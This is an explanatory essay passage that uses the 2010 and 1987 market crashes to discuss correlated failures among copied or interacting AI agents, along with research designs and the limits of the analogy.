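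Copying could make herding worse. Hammond and colleagues note that software agents are easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. They list similarity between agents as a source of correlated failures. If a hundred firms used copies of one trading model, the copies might all stop buying within the same second without being told to coordinate. Firms could reduce this risk by giving their copies different data, limits or instructions, but it isn't obvious how different the copies would have to be.

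When agents learn, researchers also can't easily tell whether a crash came from the agents' interactions or from their particular learning method. Hayes and colleagues chose simulated traders who act at random partly for this reason. Experiments that do use learning traders therefore need comparison groups. One useful design would run the same agents in the same market twice, once responding to each other and once responding only to recorded prices. A crash that happened only in the first run would be good evidence that interaction caused it.

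### Where the comparison breaks down

The 2010 crash was unusually easy to recover from. Prices rebounded within minutes because people outside the feedback loop still thought the companies were worth about as much as before the crash, and had money to buy. The exchange could stop all E-mini trading at once because every trade passed through its computers. Stock exchanges could cancel the trades with the most absurd prices that evening.

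Another system of automated agents might have none of these protections. A power cut, unlike a trade, can't be cancelled afterwards. Agents that deal with each other directly over the internet have no exchange that could pause them all. If everyone relies on the same few AI systems for advice, fewer outsiders may have an independent view of what is going wrong.

Unlike in the 2010 flash crash, prices did not recover quickly in the 1987 crash. Outside help existed, but it took a day or more to arrive.

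The comparison can also make other systems look more dangerous than they are. Trouble spreads unusually easily in financial markets because nearly everyone watches the same few prices, programs respond within milliseconds, and losses can force people to trade when they would rather wait. In many groups of AI agents, the agents may influence each other too weakly to sustain a feedback loop, or not at all, as with two delivery robots in different cities.

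That is why the crashes can't give us a probability for AI failures elsewhere, and they barely give us one for markets. Paddrik and colleagues report that researchers counted 18,520 small flash crashes in single securities between 2006 and 2012, more than ten per trading day. As of 2014, Paddrik and colleagues knew of no later event that had matched the crash of 6 May 2010 for depth, breadth and speed. Small failures were therefore common and very large ones rare, at least in that period. But the small ones had various causes, and some may have come from a single large order without any feedback.

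The simulations give exact-looking probabilities, such as the chance of a crash when a program sells 9% of volume, but these are probabilities within a model. Hayes and colleagues warn that such models don't accurately predict figures like volatility, and are more useful for showing how a result changes when a rule changes. One could reasonably conclude from their work that slower selling is safer, but not that there is a particular chance of a crash next year.

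The damage from a crash can last even when prices recover quickly. In Paulin and colleagues' model, a fund that loses all its capital permanently leaves the market, and the bank sells the fund's remaining assets. If those assets later returned to their old prices, the fund would not benefit.
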